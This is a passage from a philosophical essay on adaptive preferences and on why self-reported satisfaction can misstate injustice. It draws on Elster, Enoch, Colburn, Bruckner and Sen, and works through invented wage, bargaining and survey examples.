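# Adaptive preferences and satisfaction as a measure of redress

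## What an adaptive preference is, and how it can mislead a satisfaction score

An adaptive preference is one that a person formed or changed because her options were limited, not because she learned something about them. The social theorist Jon Elster introduced the term in *Sour Grapes* (1983, reissued 2016). A common way to judge how well a society treats its members is to ask whether they have what they want. Adaptive preferences can make this measure misleading, because people who cannot get something sometimes stop wanting it. They may then be satisfied, although nobody has given them anything.

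Elster's title refers to a fable of Aesop, which he quotes in La Fontaine's French version. A starving fox sees ripe grapes high on a trellis, cannot reach them, and declares them too green to eat. La Fontaine ends by asking whether this was not better than complaining. Elster used the fable to criticize utilitarianism, the theory that the best policy is the one that produces the most welfare, which many utilitarians understand as the satisfaction of wants. If somebody shuts the fox out of the vineyard, a utilitarian would record no loss of welfare, since the fox thinks the grapes are sour anyway. But because he thinks so only out of a conviction that he would never have them, it is hard to justify keeping the grapes from him by pointing to his preferences.

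The fox wanted the grapes and then stopped wanting them, but many of the people whom later writers discuss never wanted more than they had. *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, a survey article in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes Elster's process, in which a person gives up a desire because holding it is uncomfortable, from the lifelong habituation that the philosophers Martha Nussbaum and Amartya Sen describe. Some definitions also require that the preference be bad for the person. Ingrid Robeyns, in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, points out that Elster's notion refers only to a process. The philosopher Serene Khader, whose definition Robeyns quotes, also requires that the preference conflict with the person's basic flourishing, that she formed it in conditions that did not favour her flourishing, and that she would probably not have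 formed it in better ones. An adaptive preference can therefore be good for the person who has it under Elster's definition, but not under Khader's.

### A preference for what over what?

Every preference ranks one thing above another, and people who describe a supposed case of adaptation often forget to mention the second thing. *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* (Enoch 2020) shows why this matters with the example of a teenager who has some talent for both music and philosophy. She would most like to compose great music, but she finds out that she is nowhere near good enough and becomes a philosopher instead. Suppose that before this discovery she would have ranked composing first, philosophy second and law third. She still ranks philosophy above law, so that preference is not adaptive.

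Her preference is adaptive only if she now ranks philosophy above music, so that she would choose philosophy even if she could become a great composer. Likewise, the fox's preference has not adapted if he leaves the vineyard to look for a duller meal but still thinks the grapes are sweet.

Enoch draws his definition from examples like these. A preference is adaptive when information about what is feasible has changed how a person ranks the same options, even though that information had no direct bearing on how desirable the options are. He also applies the idea to choices, decisions, consent and commitments of principle. A woman who upholds her community's customs, for example, may be acting on her values, and it would be odd to call those values tastes.

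### Four things that look like adaptation

A person who picks the best of several bad options adapts her choice to her circumstances without changing how she ranks the options. John Stuart Mill argued in 1859 that the state should not forcibly suppress Mormon polygamy, since the women took part voluntarily. When a woman prefers to become a man's third wife, Enoch asks what alternative she is comparing it with. If the alternative is to stay unmarried in the same community, her preference may be quite rational, and it is not adaptive in any interesting sense. If she would also choose to be a third wife over life in a more equal society, even if she could have that life, adaptation becomes a more plausible explanation.

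According to *Adaptive Preference Tradeoffs*, the prevailing view, especially among those who follow Khader's taxonomy, is that forced trade-offs count as adaptive preferences. The paper's example is a mother who cannot feed her daughter and realises that the girl's survival depends on a marriage to a financially stable man. The paper argues against this classification, and the narrower usage, which excludes forced trade-offs, seems better for interpreting satisfaction scores. The mother presumably still wishes that her daughter could eat without the marriage, and an honest survey answer can reveal this discontent, whereas adaptation in the narrow sense can remove it.

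Preferences based on false beliefs are a separate case. The National Humanities Center's *The Making of African American Identity*, which collects excerpts from nineteenth-century slave narratives, includes Harriet Jacobs's account of a slaveholder who told her that a runaway friend of hers was starving in New York and had begged him to take her back. Jacobs later stayed with this friend and found her living in comfort. Jacobs wrote that many enslaved people believed such stories and thought so hard a freedom was not worth leaving slavery for. Learning the truth might have been enough to reverse that preference.

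The fox is harder to place, because he too believes something false. Breakey, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* (2010), stresses that the fox not only drops a desire he cannot fulfil but also concludes that nobody would want the grapes. Enoch thinks this is more than another mistaken belief, because the fox formed it in response to his own failure. The height of a trellis is no evidence about the taste of grapes. The belief is therefore itself adaptive, and so is the preference that depends on it. Still, Enoch considers the fox a less than ideal example for a concept now applied to cases of oppression.

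Giving up a goal because it would require too much sacrifice is ordinary prudence. A fox who learns that getting the grapes would exhaust or endanger him has a relevant reason to walk away, and he may still prefer having grapes to not having them, all else being equal. The teenager might likewise abandon composing once she learned what it would do to her personal relationships. Sometimes the sacrifice is unjust. Enoch allows that a woman may stay in a community that treats her badly because leaving would require her to give up too much, and that her decision may be perfectly rational even though others were wrong to put her in that position. She has not come to like the treatment. Breakey draws the same distinction, saying that in real adaptation the person stops preferring the original option, rather than merely pursuing one that is easier or more likely to succeed.

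Finally, some people still want what they always wanted but say otherwise. Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery in Maryland, wrote in 1855 that slaveholders sent spies to find out what the people they enslaved thought of their condition. The enslaved learned to keep quiet or to speak well of their masters, especially to strangers. James Curry wrote in 1840 that when he was a boy, a white visitor remarked that the boy might one day want to be free. If the man had asked him directly, Curry wrote, he would have answered "No, Sir", although enslaved people constantly talked about freedom among themselves.

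These witnesses got away and published their stories, so they were not a representative sample. An unnamed runaway, whose recollections appear in the same National Humanities Center collection, wrote in 1838 that everyone had to look pleased when the master was watching. The runaway also remembered people who grew angry at any talk of a free country and thought it best to bear their lot. We can't tell from the passage whether these people had adapted, despaired or only wanted to avoid trouble. But the testimony does establish that a statement of contentment is poor evidence when the speaker has reason to fear the listener.

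An outsider will often find it difficult to tell which of these descriptions fits. Robeyns passes on Khader's warning that investigators may mistake an external constraint for a fact about someone's psychology, misread a trade-off a person is making between different parts of her wellbeing, or fail to recognise a good life in an unfamiliar culture or class. Enoch adds that even where an inquiry could settle the matter, it may require morally unacceptable means.

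### The fox, the enslaved person, the wife and the disabled person

Four examples are useful for testing any claim about adaptation. The fox is the simplest and raises the least concern about justice, since nobody in the fable has wronged him.

The enslaved person who says he is content suffers one of the gravest wrongs one human being can do to another, though he may not be sincere. He has not adapted if he is hiding his discontent, but if he means what he says, he is a contented subject, a person who lives under an injustice and is sincerely satisfied with that life.

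In another example, Enoch describes a woman in a highly conservative society, perhaps in South Asia, who underfeeds herself so that her husband and sons can eat far more than they need. He takes the example from the philosopher Natalie Stoljar, who drew on reports by Khader. Unlike the fox, this woman may never have wanted anything else. Her preference is clear, but the alternative she is comparing it with is not. She may be giving up food to avoid punishment by her community. But if she would make the same choice in a household where nobody expected it of her, her preference looks adaptive.

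The disabled person who rates her life highly is a different sort of case. Citing the philosopher Peter Railton, Enoch mentions research on patients with a colostomy, an operation that leads the bowel to an opening in the abdomen, where a bag collects the waste. People with a permanent colostomy report more wellbeing than they had expected, and more than patients whose colostomy is temporary, yet they would still prefer to live without one. Their contentment has adapted but their preference has not, so Enoch does not count them as having adaptive preferences, and he sees nothing irrational in their attitude. Research on one medical condition cannot settle what people with other disabilities prefer, but it does show that people can be content with their situation and still prefer a different one. A disability also does not by itself mean that anybody has wronged the person who has it, though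 others may well owe her access or support that she does not get.

### Satisfaction scores and the underpaid worker

A satisfaction metric scores a situation by how content people say they are, or by how far it meets their wants. The utilitarian's tally of satisfied wants is one such metric. Governments more often rely on surveys of life satisfaction, in which people rate their lives as a whole, usually from 0 to 10. The OECD's *Core and extended survey modules* (2025) recommends the question "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?", where 0 means "not at all satisfied" and 10 means "completely satisfied". Statisticians can publish the mean, but the OECD also wants them to report the spread of answers and the share of people who answer 4 or lower.

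The OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025) reports that by 2023 close to 90% of member countries collected life satisfaction data in nationally representative household surveys, and over 80% did so every year. Life satisfaction is part of subjective wellbeing, a group of self-reported measures that also covers day-to-day feelings. The OECD treats subjective wellbeing as one component of a good life, alongside income, health, safety and others, and does not present a high score as proof that people have everything that others owe them.

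The OECD tells interviewers that the life satisfaction question asks for a considered evaluation, not a passing mood. To make that evaluation, people need a standard. A person's aspiration level is the standard they consider good enough. It can rise or fall with circumstances, and Robeyns quotes Sen's remark that feasibility enters into "what we dare to desire".

An invented worker shows why this matters. He and all his numbers serve only as an illustration, and the formula is much cruder than any real person's judgement. His employer owes him a wage of 8 and pays him 4. For every unit by which his pay falls short of his aspiration, he loses one point of satisfaction:

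Satisfaction = 10 − (aspiration − outcome)

The worker aspires to 8, the wage he has a right to. His satisfaction is therefore 10 − (8 − 4) = 6.

His score can reach 10 in two ways. The employer can pay him 8, which gives 10 − (8 − 8) = 10. This is redress, which means giving a wronged person his due by ending the wrong, restoring what somebody took from him, or compensating him. (The example leaves aside any arrears from earlier weeks.) Alternatively, his aspiration can fall to 4 while his wage stays at 4. This gives 10 − (4 − 4) = 10, although the employer still owes him 4. This is reshaping, which means removing dissatisfaction by changing what people want or expect while their circumstances stay the same.

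The worker has a claim, meaning something that another person owes him by right. A claim ends when the other person meets it or when its holder validly waives it. The employer has not yet met this one, and the worker's lower aspiration is not obviously a waiver.

| What happens | Wage paid | Aspiration | Satisfaction felt | Score reported | Wage still due |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
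| Employer pays in full | 8 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Aspiration falls | 4 | 4 | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Wage falls, and aspiration falls further | 3 | 4 | 9 | 9 | 5 |
| Wage rises, and aspiration rises as much | 6 | 10 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Worker uses the scale differently | 4 | 8 | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| Worker hides his discontent | 4 | 8 | 6 | 10 | 4 |

The formula includes the wage the worker receives and the wage he aspires to, but not the wage his employer owes him. As long as he aspires to exactly what he has a right to, the gap between his score and 10 equals the debt, so the score is a good guide to the injustice. Once his aspiration changes, the gap no longer equals the debt, and his score can even rise while the debt grows. If the employer cuts the wage to 3 and the worker comes to regard 4 as good enough, his score rises from 6 to 9 while the debt grows from 4 to 5. His score can also stay the same while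 the debt shrinks, as happens if the employer makes up half the shortfall and the worker's aspiration rises by the same amount.

All of this can happen even if the worker has no adaptive preference in Enoch's strict sense. Like the colostomy patients, he may still prefer 8 to 4 but no longer judge his pay by what he would prefer. The formula gives the same 10 in either case, so reshaping has to include changed expectations as well as changed wants.

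He can also report a 10 without feeling any better. He might be afraid of whoever reads the survey, as Curry was afraid of his master's visitor. Or his answer might reflect a scale shift, a change in what a person means by a given number on a survey scale, with no change in feeling or circumstances. Perhaps he once took "completely satisfied" to mean that nothing was missing and now takes it to mean as satisfied as anyone in his trade ever is. A person's surroundings can set the standard he uses. When people asked Douglass whether his master was kind, he never said no, and he did not think this was utterly false, because he measured kindness by the standard of the slaveholders around him. How often real survey answers shift in this way is an empirical question that an invented example can't answer.

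Apart from the misreported scores, there are two 10s that the worker sincerely feels. If satisfaction is all that counts, they are equally good, and the second costs the employer nothing. Those who reject this conclusion disagree about why it is wrong. Elster objects to how the preference arose. Capability theorists such as Sen and Nussbaum look at capabilities, a person's real opportunities to do or be something of value, and a man on half his wage has fewer of them however he feels. Enoch asks whether injustice helped to cause the preference, because he thinks such a preference falls short of autonomy, which means directing one's life by one's own values and decisions. Breakey, by contrast, defends one kind of adaptation as a sensible way to be happier when we can't have everything.

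## Elster's view: wants formed by sour grapes carry no authority

Elster objects to the contented worker's score of 10 because of how the worker became content. In *Sour grapes – utilitarianism and the genesis of wants* (1982), he asks why the satisfaction of wants should decide what is just if the available options have already shaped those wants. For example, a government that bars a group from an occupation cannot defend the bar by pointing to the group's lack of interest if the bar caused it.

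People with adaptive preferences can be consistent. Mongin (1991), in *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy*, explains that Elster uses two theories of rationality. The thin theory takes a person's preferences as given and asks whether they are consistent. The broad theory also asks whether the beliefs and desires themselves are rational. A fox who dislikes grapes and walks away from them is rational under the thin theory, so any criticism of him has to come from the broad one.

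### A process behind the person's back

Wanting many things you cannot have is hard to live with, and Elster thinks this tension can set off a causal process that removes the wants. His example is the reduction of cognitive dissonance, the psychologist Leon Festinger's term for how people relieve the discomfort of conflicting attitudes. The process takes place "behind my back", as Elster puts it, and a drive regulates it, rather than a conscious desire or a decision to change. He supports the idea of such drives with the opposite phenomenon, in which a person prefers London while living in Paris and Paris while living in London. Nobody would choose such preferences, so something other than choice must produce them.

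When people's circumstances change, learning from experience also changes what they want. Elster discusses farm labourers who stay in the countryside although factory workers earn more. Sen had suggested that their reluctance to move might deserve less weight if their tastes would change after the move. Elster thinks the reason for the change matters. A labourer who learns what city life is like and comes to prefer it will usually still prefer it after going back to the countryside. If he has only got used to the city, or resigned himself to it, he will prefer the countryside again once he returns. Elster therefore treats reversibility as the practical sign of adaptation, though he concedes that it is imperfect, since addictions can be irreversible too.

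Utilitarians can account for learning by giving more weight to people who have tried both ways of life, but this doesn't work for habituation. If people come to prefer wherever they are, a planner could move anyone anywhere and get their approval afterwards, so consulting their preferences would be pointless.

In precommitment, a person deliberately limits her own options because of what she already wants. Elster notes that some people marry so that they will not leave each other on a whim. In adaptation, the limits come first and cause the wants. The order of cause and effect also matters when subjects glorify their rulers. Following the historian Paul Veyne's work on authority in classical antiquity, Elster argues that oppressed people may invent an ideology that justifies their oppression without having invented the oppression itself.

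Elster also distinguishes adaptation from deliberate manipulation by others, which he condemns outright. Rulers benefit when their subjects want little, but he thinks subjects adapt because they would find constant frustration intolerable. He also claims, again following Veyne, that rulers can instil convenient beliefs and values only if they do not deliberately try to. This seems too strong. The slaveholder who lied to Harriet Jacobs about her runaway friend was presumably trying to make freedom look unattractive, and by her account many people believed such lies. Still, Elster needs only the weaker claim that people can adapt without anyone manipulating them.

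Elster's most important contrast is between adaptation and character planning, in which a person notices that she is frustrated, understands why, and sets out to change what she wants, as Stoic and Buddhist philosophers recommend. She acts on a second-order desire, a desire about what to desire. Elster also expects a planner to be able to adjust her wants to exactly what is possible, while adaptation tends to overshoot and leave people wanting less than they could get. He expects planners to tend to raise their opinion of what they have, while people who adapt usually lower their opinion of what is out of reach. A man in a less than perfect marriage can dwell on the defects of the women who rejected him or cultivate the good points of the woman who accepted him. Either will reduce his frustration, but Elster thinks the second leaves him better off.

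These differences are only tendencies. Elster says that, in general, we can tell adaptation from character planning only by looking at how the person came to have the want. Direct evidence about this is usually unavailable, as he admits, and a life satisfaction survey does not provide it.

### No guidance, or bad guidance

Elster's two objections apply to different kinds of utilitarian. An ordinal utilitarian knows only how each person ranks the options. A cardinal utilitarian also assigns amounts of satisfaction, which she can add up across people.

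The ordinal utilitarian may get no guidance at all from people's preferences. In his preface to the 2016 edition of *Sour grapes*, the philosopher Richard Holton describes the extreme case, in which preferences adapt without limit and whatever we do will satisfy them. A government that wanted to satisfy pensioners could then pay a generous pension or none and succeed either way. Real people do not adapt without limit, but a milder version of the problem arises whenever they come to prefer the policy they live under. They then rank one policy higher before the change and the other higher after it, and we cannot tell from the rankings alone which set to use.

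The cardinal utilitarian does get an answer, but Elster thinks it is sometimes wrong. Satisfaction from resignation may look the same on a "hedonometer", an imaginary instrument for measuring pleasure, as the satisfaction of autonomous wants, but Elster holds that we should still distinguish between them. Holton uses the fable to make the point, saying that the fox would have done better if we had given him the grapes, however good he is at making the best of things.

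Elster acknowledges that this objection relies on an intuition. He grants that nobody understands very well what role intuitions should play in ethics, since they may reflect only a culture or human biology. But he does not see how a theory of justice could do without them, and he considers a theory bad if it implies that people should solve their conflicts by taking tranquillisers.

### The Industrial Revolution

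Elster's main example is the question of whether the Industrial Revolution in Britain was a good thing. Historians who ask what happened to welfare between 1750 and 1850 have studied wages, mortality, illness and employment. Elster thinks they should also ask what people wanted, because wants may have risen faster than the means of satisfying them. He offers no data on this and attaches no numbers to the example. Instead he imagines three states of society. State *x* is pre-industrial, state *y* is industrial, and state *z* is an industrial society in which more people share the benefits or everyone gets more of them. People have one set of utility functions, *u*, when they live in *x*, and another set, *v*, when they live in *y*. In the cardinal version he makes three assumptions:

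- Judged by *u*, total satisfaction is higher in *x* than it would be in *y* or *z*.
- Judged by *v*, total satisfaction is higher in *z* than in *y*, and higher in *y* than in *x*.
- Total satisfaction in *x* judged by *u* is higher than total satisfaction in *y* judged by *v*.

The totals in this table are invented, but they meet all three assumptions:

| Wants people have | Total in *x* | Total in *y* | Total in *z* |
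|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-industrial (*u*) | 10 | 7 | 6 |
| Industrial (*v*) | 2 | 6 | 9 |

Before industrialisation, people get 10 units of satisfaction and would not prefer either alternative. Afterwards they get 6 and would rather have *z*. They are less satisfied than people were before, but they would hate to go back, because with their new wants the old life would give them only 2.

An ordinal utilitarian can say only that *x* is better by the old preferences and *y* by the new ones. A cardinal utilitarian compares 10 with 6 and has to recommend *x*. Elster finds this unacceptable, because the people in *y* have been freed from adaptive preferences. They now want more than they can get, which he takes as a sign that their possibilities no longer determine their wants. He quotes Friedrich Engels, who thought that pre-industrial life was cosy but not worthy of human beings.

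Elster says that there must be cases in which the autonomy of wants overrides their satisfaction, but he does not claim that adaptive wants count for nothing, and he gives no rule for weighing autonomy against satisfaction. He also does not think that people should pursue ever more material goods. Past some point, he says, that pursuit enslaves them to addictive preferences, though he denies that early industrial society had reached that point.

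Elster also points out a gap in his argument. People in *y* might be frustrated because they expected too much, not because they had come to want more. He cites *The American Soldier*, a 1949 study that found more frustration about promotion in the services where soldiers had better chances of it. The sociologist Robert Merton attributed this to excessive hopes. A utilitarian could disregard frustration that comes from irrational expectations and argue that industrialisation would not have made people worse off if their expectations had been realistic. Elster gives two replies, though he does not fully trust either. He says that even a person who knows her chances are modest may become acutely dissatisfied, and he doubts that our acceptance of a moral theory should depend on such facts. The gap mostly affects whether the Industrial Revolution was really a case of this kind. If such a case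 is possible, the cardinal utilitarian still has to say that people should have stayed in *x*.

Something similar could happen to the invented worker. Suppose he earns 4, regards 4 as good enough and has a satisfaction score of 10. Then a union wins him a wage of 5, and he starts to aspire to the 8 he is owed. His satisfaction falls to 10 − (8 − 5) = 7, while the unpaid part of his wage shrinks from 4 to 3. A manager who looked only at the score would conclude that the raise had made things worse.

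### Was the person free to do otherwise?

If adaptive wants deserve less weight, we need a way to identify them. Elster develops his test in a discussion of freedom. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin had argued that freedom cannot be just the ability to do what one wants, since we could then make people freer by conditioning them to want less. Elster replies that freedom is the ability to do what one autonomously wants to do. He admits that he cannot define an autonomous want. He can list many processes that make wants non-autonomous, but he cannot conclude that a want is autonomous just because none of them took place.

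Elster thinks he can rule out adaptation in some cases. If a person wants to do something and knows she is free to do it or not, necessity cannot have shaped her want. A want that fails this test may still be her own, since someone with no alternative might have chosen the same thing anyway. For such cases Elster offers weaker evidence. If a person wants to do many other things that she is not free to do, her constraints probably do not shape her wants in general.

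An enslaved man's sincere wish to stay with his master fails Elster's test because he is free to stay but not free to leave. If he also longs to learn to read and to live with his wife on another plantation, and his master forbids both, Elster would see some reason to believe that the wish to stay is not adaptive either. If he wants nothing that his master denies him, the wish is more suspect. An enslaved woman who wants to escape is a much easier case. She is not free to do what she wants, and Elster accepts this as proof that a lack of alternatives did not produce the want.

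Suppose the master frees the man and he stays anyway. Whether he passes the test depends on what we mean by "free", and Elster leaves aside the difference between formal freedom and real ability. A man with no money and no safe place to go is not really free to leave. Even if he has both, a want he formed over decades of slavery might persist after slavery ends. The test covers only his present options, although Elster ends his essay by saying that "ethics needs history". Elster could answer that adaptive preferences are reversible, so a want that survives the change is probably not adaptive. But that is an empirical claim, and it seems weakest for people who have never known anything else.

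The fox also fails, because he wants to leave the grapes alone and is not free to do otherwise. We could find out more by lowering the trellis. If he then knows he can reach the grapes and still walks past them, he passes.

Elster tentatively adds a further condition that a change in the available options should never completely reverse a preference. A fox who liked grapes better than raspberries may become indifferent between them when the grapes are out of reach, but he should not come to like raspberries better. Elster's harshest example is a person who, while free, would rather be a prisoner in a concentration camp than a guard, and who, once imprisoned, would rather be a guard than a free civilian. The condition would rule out the preference of a fox who now prefers to go without grapes, but not the indifference of one who had merely stopped caring about them, even if the same blind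 process was responsible.

The freedom test is also less useful for goods than for actions, because people can almost always decline a good. For questions of welfare, Elster therefore argues from probability that the fewer options a person has, and the less her wants go beyond them, the more likely the options shaped her wants. By this reasoning, a rating of 10 from somebody with very few options should prompt further inquiry.

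### Colburn and Bruckner on hidden causes

These tests help sort wants, but they do not explain what is wrong with an adaptive one. Mongin complains more generally that Elster tries to do without a full theory of rational desire while taking up questions that belong to such a theory. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences*, agrees with Elster that adaptation undermines autonomy but finds his explanation inadequate.

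Colburn's own answer is covert influence, which is influence on a preference that the person is necessarily unaware explains it. Ordinary ignorance is not enough, since people could learn the causes of many of their tastes without those tastes changing. But the fox could hardly recognize that he thinks the grapes are sour only because he cannot reach them, and still think so for that reason. According to Colburn, covert influence undermines autonomy because it makes a person's preferences less the result of her own decisions.

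This also gives him a principled way to separate adaptation from character planning, because the planner has decided to change her wants. Colburn allows that she may even use covert methods. If she cannot change her wants by herself, she might ask an expert in covert persuasion to do it, and the decision to ask would still be hers.

Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, replies that Colburn has not established that anything is wrong with preferences formed in this way. Part of the disagreement is about two meanings of "reason". A causal reason explains how a person came to have a preference, while a justificatory reason counts in favour of having it. Someone might discover that her preference for ice cream has a silly cause and keep it anyway, because she can still have good reasons to eat ice cream.

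Colburn could respond by adding what Bruckner calls a repudiation condition. Roughly, a covert influence would then be objectionable only if the person would reject the preference once she knew where it came from. Bruckner, who defends adaptive preferences more generally, says the person should reflect on both the content of the preference and the process that formed it.

Bruckner seems right that a hidden cause is not a defect by itself. But the repudiation condition relies entirely on the person's own judgment, which deprivation may also have shaped. Suppose the underpaid worker learns that years of low pay led him to expect little, and he says he is glad to be rid of the old ambition. His contentment then meets the amended standard, even though his wage is still 4.

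### Nobody wronged the fox

Colburn mentions the philosopher David Zimmerman's worry about people whose options have shrunk dramatically and who consciously try to eliminate the desires that make them unhappy. Zimmerman calls this self-abnegation. He finds it much more troubling than ordinary character planning and doubts that Elster can tell the two apart.

Suppose the worker notices that wanting 8 makes him miserable, reads the Stoics, and trains himself over a year to regard 4 as enough. No unconscious drive changed his wants, and he knows exactly why they changed. Elster and Colburn would have trouble finding a fault in the origin of his contentment, yet his employer still owes him 4. The fox's preference is the standard example of a faulty origin, but nobody owes him any grapes. Whether a want has a faulty origin therefore doesn't show whether there is an injustice. This is one reason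 to look instead, as Enoch does, at whether an injustice helped to cause the preference.

Elster could accept all of this, because he was asking a different question, whether the satisfaction of wants should be the criterion of justice. His argument gives us good reason to say no. If low pay made the worker content, the employer cannot cite the worker's contentment to show that the pay is fair. But what the employer owes depends on what wage the worker has a right to, and we cannot learn that from the history of the worker's wants.

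Elster compares his approach to other theories that judge things by their history, such as Robert Nozick's theory of justice, in which the justice of a distribution depends on the sequence of transfers that led to it. The comparison is only partly apt, because a record of transfers can show that one person took something from another and should give it back, while the history of someone's wants may show only what went on in his own mind.

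The origin of a want may still matter when somebody gives up a claim. If the worker tells his employer to keep the money, we should ask whether he decided this for himself or had lost the ability to want more. Elster's and Colburn's accounts could help us answer that. But the worker who trained himself to be content has not given up his claim, because he stopped minding the debt without telling his employer to keep the money.

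## The capability view: a contented person can still be deprived

The worker who trains himself to be content with a wage of 4 can still buy only what 4 buys. If that doesn't cover decent food or a visit to a doctor, he goes without, however content he feels. Capability theorists therefore judge his situation by what he is able to do and be, and don't need to know how he became content.

Functionings are the things a person does or is. Examples in Sen's *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts* (1987) include being well nourished, avoiding preventable illness, reading and writing, taking part in the life of the community, and appearing in public without shame. A capability is the real opportunity to achieve a functioning. Someone who fasts may eat as little as someone who is starving, but only the person fasting could have a meal if she wanted one.

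Capabilities also differ from resources. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen’s Capability Approach* explains that people vary in how well they can turn the same resources into functionings. A pregnant woman has particular nutritional needs, for example, and a person with a physical disability may need special equipment to get around. Two workers on the same wage can therefore have unequal capabilities.

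### What utility leaves out

In this debate, "utility" means pleasure, happiness or the satisfaction of desires. In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), Sen argued that utility is a poor measure of how well off a person is because it neglects their physical condition and their own judgement about what kind of life is worth living.

Physical conditions such as hunger and illness affect a person's utility only if they affect how she feels or what she wants, yet undernourishment is bad for her whether or not she complains of it. In a passage that Robeyns quotes in her LibreTexts chapter, Sen says that somebody ill-fed, unsheltered and sick can still rank high in happiness after learning "to take pleasure in small mercies".

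The other is the person's own act of valuing, in which she considers different lives and judges which is better. Wanting something is not the same as judging it valuable. The worker may have stopped wanting 8 because wanting it was painful and pointless, but if asked, he might say without hesitation that a life on 8 would be better than his present one. A satisfaction score does not include this judgement. Part of Sen's complaint is that utility ignores what the person thinks, so he is not simply replacing the person's view with a doctor's.

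Sen's objection, unlike Elster's, doesn't depend on people adapting irrationally. He says that deprived people may be used to inequality, unaware that society could change, without hope, or convinced that the established order is legitimate. It then makes sense for them to enjoy small mercies and want only what seems feasible, since this protects them from disappointment, but they are still deprived. Sen's objection therefore applies equally to the worker who deliberately lowered his aspirations, a case Elster's account had trouble with.

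### When a person does not count her own interests

Some anthropological writers have doubted whether personal welfare is a useful idea everywhere. They observed that a typical rural Indian woman, if asked about her own welfare, might find the question unintelligible or answer by describing her family's welfare. Sen takes the observation seriously but rejects the conclusion. Such perceptions vary within traditional societies, and they can change when women take paid work or become politically active. They can also help sustain inequality, because a person who doesn't think she has separate interests is unlikely to protest when others get more food or medical care.

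Sen explains the last point with a theory of bargaining. Members of a household gain by cooperating, but their interests conflict over how to divide the gains. He expects a person to get a worse deal if she would be worse off if cooperation broke down, if others think she contributes less, or if she gives little weight to her own wellbeing when judging what is in her interest.

Sen gives no numbers, but an invented example shows how the weight a wife gives her own wellbeing could affect the outcome. She and her husband have 12 units of food to divide, and neither gets any if they fail to agree. The mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the division that maximizes the product of the two people's gains. If each counts only their own food, they get 6 units each, and the product is 6 × 6 = 36. Now suppose the wife gives three-quarters of the weight to her own food and one-quarter to her husband's,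 while he still counts only his own. Nash's solution then gives her 3 units and him 9. Her perceived interest is ¾ × 3 + ¼ × 9 = 4.5, so the product is 9 × 4.5 = 40.5, compared with 36 for an equal split.

She now eats 3 units, half as much as before, but her perceived interest of 4.5 makes her situation look better than it is. Her low regard for her own needs has helped cause the deprivation and hide it.

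Of course, she may care about her family for good reasons. Sen distinguishes a person's wellbeing from her agency, which includes her pursuit of goals other than her own wellbeing. A mother who goes hungry to feed her children may achieve what she most wants. But she is still hungry, and we would misdescribe her situation if we counted her success as nourishment.

Mortality is a useful check because it doesn't depend on anybody's perceptions. Sen reports about 93 women for every 100 men in India, compared with 102 in Africa. At the African ratio, India would have had about 30 million more women. Within India, the ratio ranged from 87 or 88 in Haryana and Punjab, where women did little paid work outside the home, to 103 in Kerala. These comparisons can't isolate the effect of women's views of their own interests, but they suggest that women in some regions were getting much less of what keeps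 people alive.

### Do deprived people fail to notice that they are ill?

Sen's best-known evidence about self-assessment comes from a survey that the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health carried out in Singur, near Calcutta, in 1944, the year after the great Bengal famine. *Morbidity in India since 1944* (Srinivasan, Muraleedharan and Pratap, 2017) describes it as the very first survey of public health. Sen compared the answers of widows and widowers. Nearly half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but fewer than 3 in 100 widows did. He found it hard to believe that the widows were so much healthier, and thought they had come to accept their condition.

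This reading is plausible, given how much else we know about the position of widows in rural Bengal. But the two groups may have differed in age and in other ways, and we cannot tell from the answers alone how ill the widows were.

Sen later made a similar argument about whole states. *Health* (Sen, 2002), an editorial in the British Medical Journal, contrasts the "internal" view of health, based on the patient's own perceptions, with the "external" view of doctors and pathologists. Kerala had the highest literacy and longevity of any Indian state, but also by far the highest rate of reported illness. Bihar, which had low longevity and poor schools and medical facilities, had the lowest. Disease by disease, people in the United States reported even more illness than people in Kerala. Sen concluded that people with more education and better health care are more likely to recognise their illnesses.

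However, people in Kerala might report more illness partly because they live longer. Srinivasan and colleagues cite a study of Kerala in which the odds of reporting an ailment were more than four times as high for people over 60 as for young adults. Easier access to health care could also create artificial differences in reported illness, according to the study.

Comparisons between individuals are a more serious problem for Sen. If disadvantaged people fail to notice illness, we might expect less educated people to report less of it. Subramanian and colleagues (2009) tested this in *Are self-reports of health and morbidities in developing countries misleading?*, using Indian household surveys from the 1990s and 2004, and found the opposite. According to a summary by Srinivasan and colleagues, people with no education had about 2.5 times the odds of reporting sickness in the previous 15 days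 as people with post-secondary education. Srinivasan and colleagues also found, in a 2014 national survey, that people of lower social and economic status tended to report worse health.

These results count against the strong claim that deprivation makes people report less illness than the better off. But the poor can report more illness than the rich and still underreport it. In a hypothetical population, 60% of the poor and 20% of the rich are ill. If only half of the ill poor people notice their illness, and all of the ill rich people do, then 30% of the poor and 20% of the rich will report illness. A survey would correctly show that the poor are sicker, but it would show a gap of 10 percentage points instead of 40.

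Some evidence supports a pattern like this. *Does Reporting Heterogeneity Bias the Measurement of Health Disparities?* cites research in which income-related inequality was usually greater in malnutrition and mortality than in self-assessed health. Onur and Velamuri (2018), in *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India*, compared survey answers with diagnostic tests on the same people and found that the answers substantially understated hypertension and lung disease. This is stronger evidence of underreporting than a comparison of two states, but an overall shortfall doesn't show whether poor people underreport more than rich people.

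The surveys also have more ordinary defects. Srinivasan and colleagues note that one member of a household may answer for another, so an answer about a woman's health may not come from her. The official definition of illness has also changed. Early rounds of India's National Sample Survey asked about observable signs, such as whether a person had stayed in bed for at least 24 hours, while later rounds relied more on whether the person felt ill.

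Not knowing that you have high blood pressure is different from having learned to want less. A diagnosis might change a person's view of her health at once, as the truth about New York might have changed the minds of people who believed the slaveholders' stories. The health data therefore support Sen's claim that people's assessment of their health can differ from their physical condition, but they are only indirect evidence that people's desires adapt.

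### Who should get two more units?

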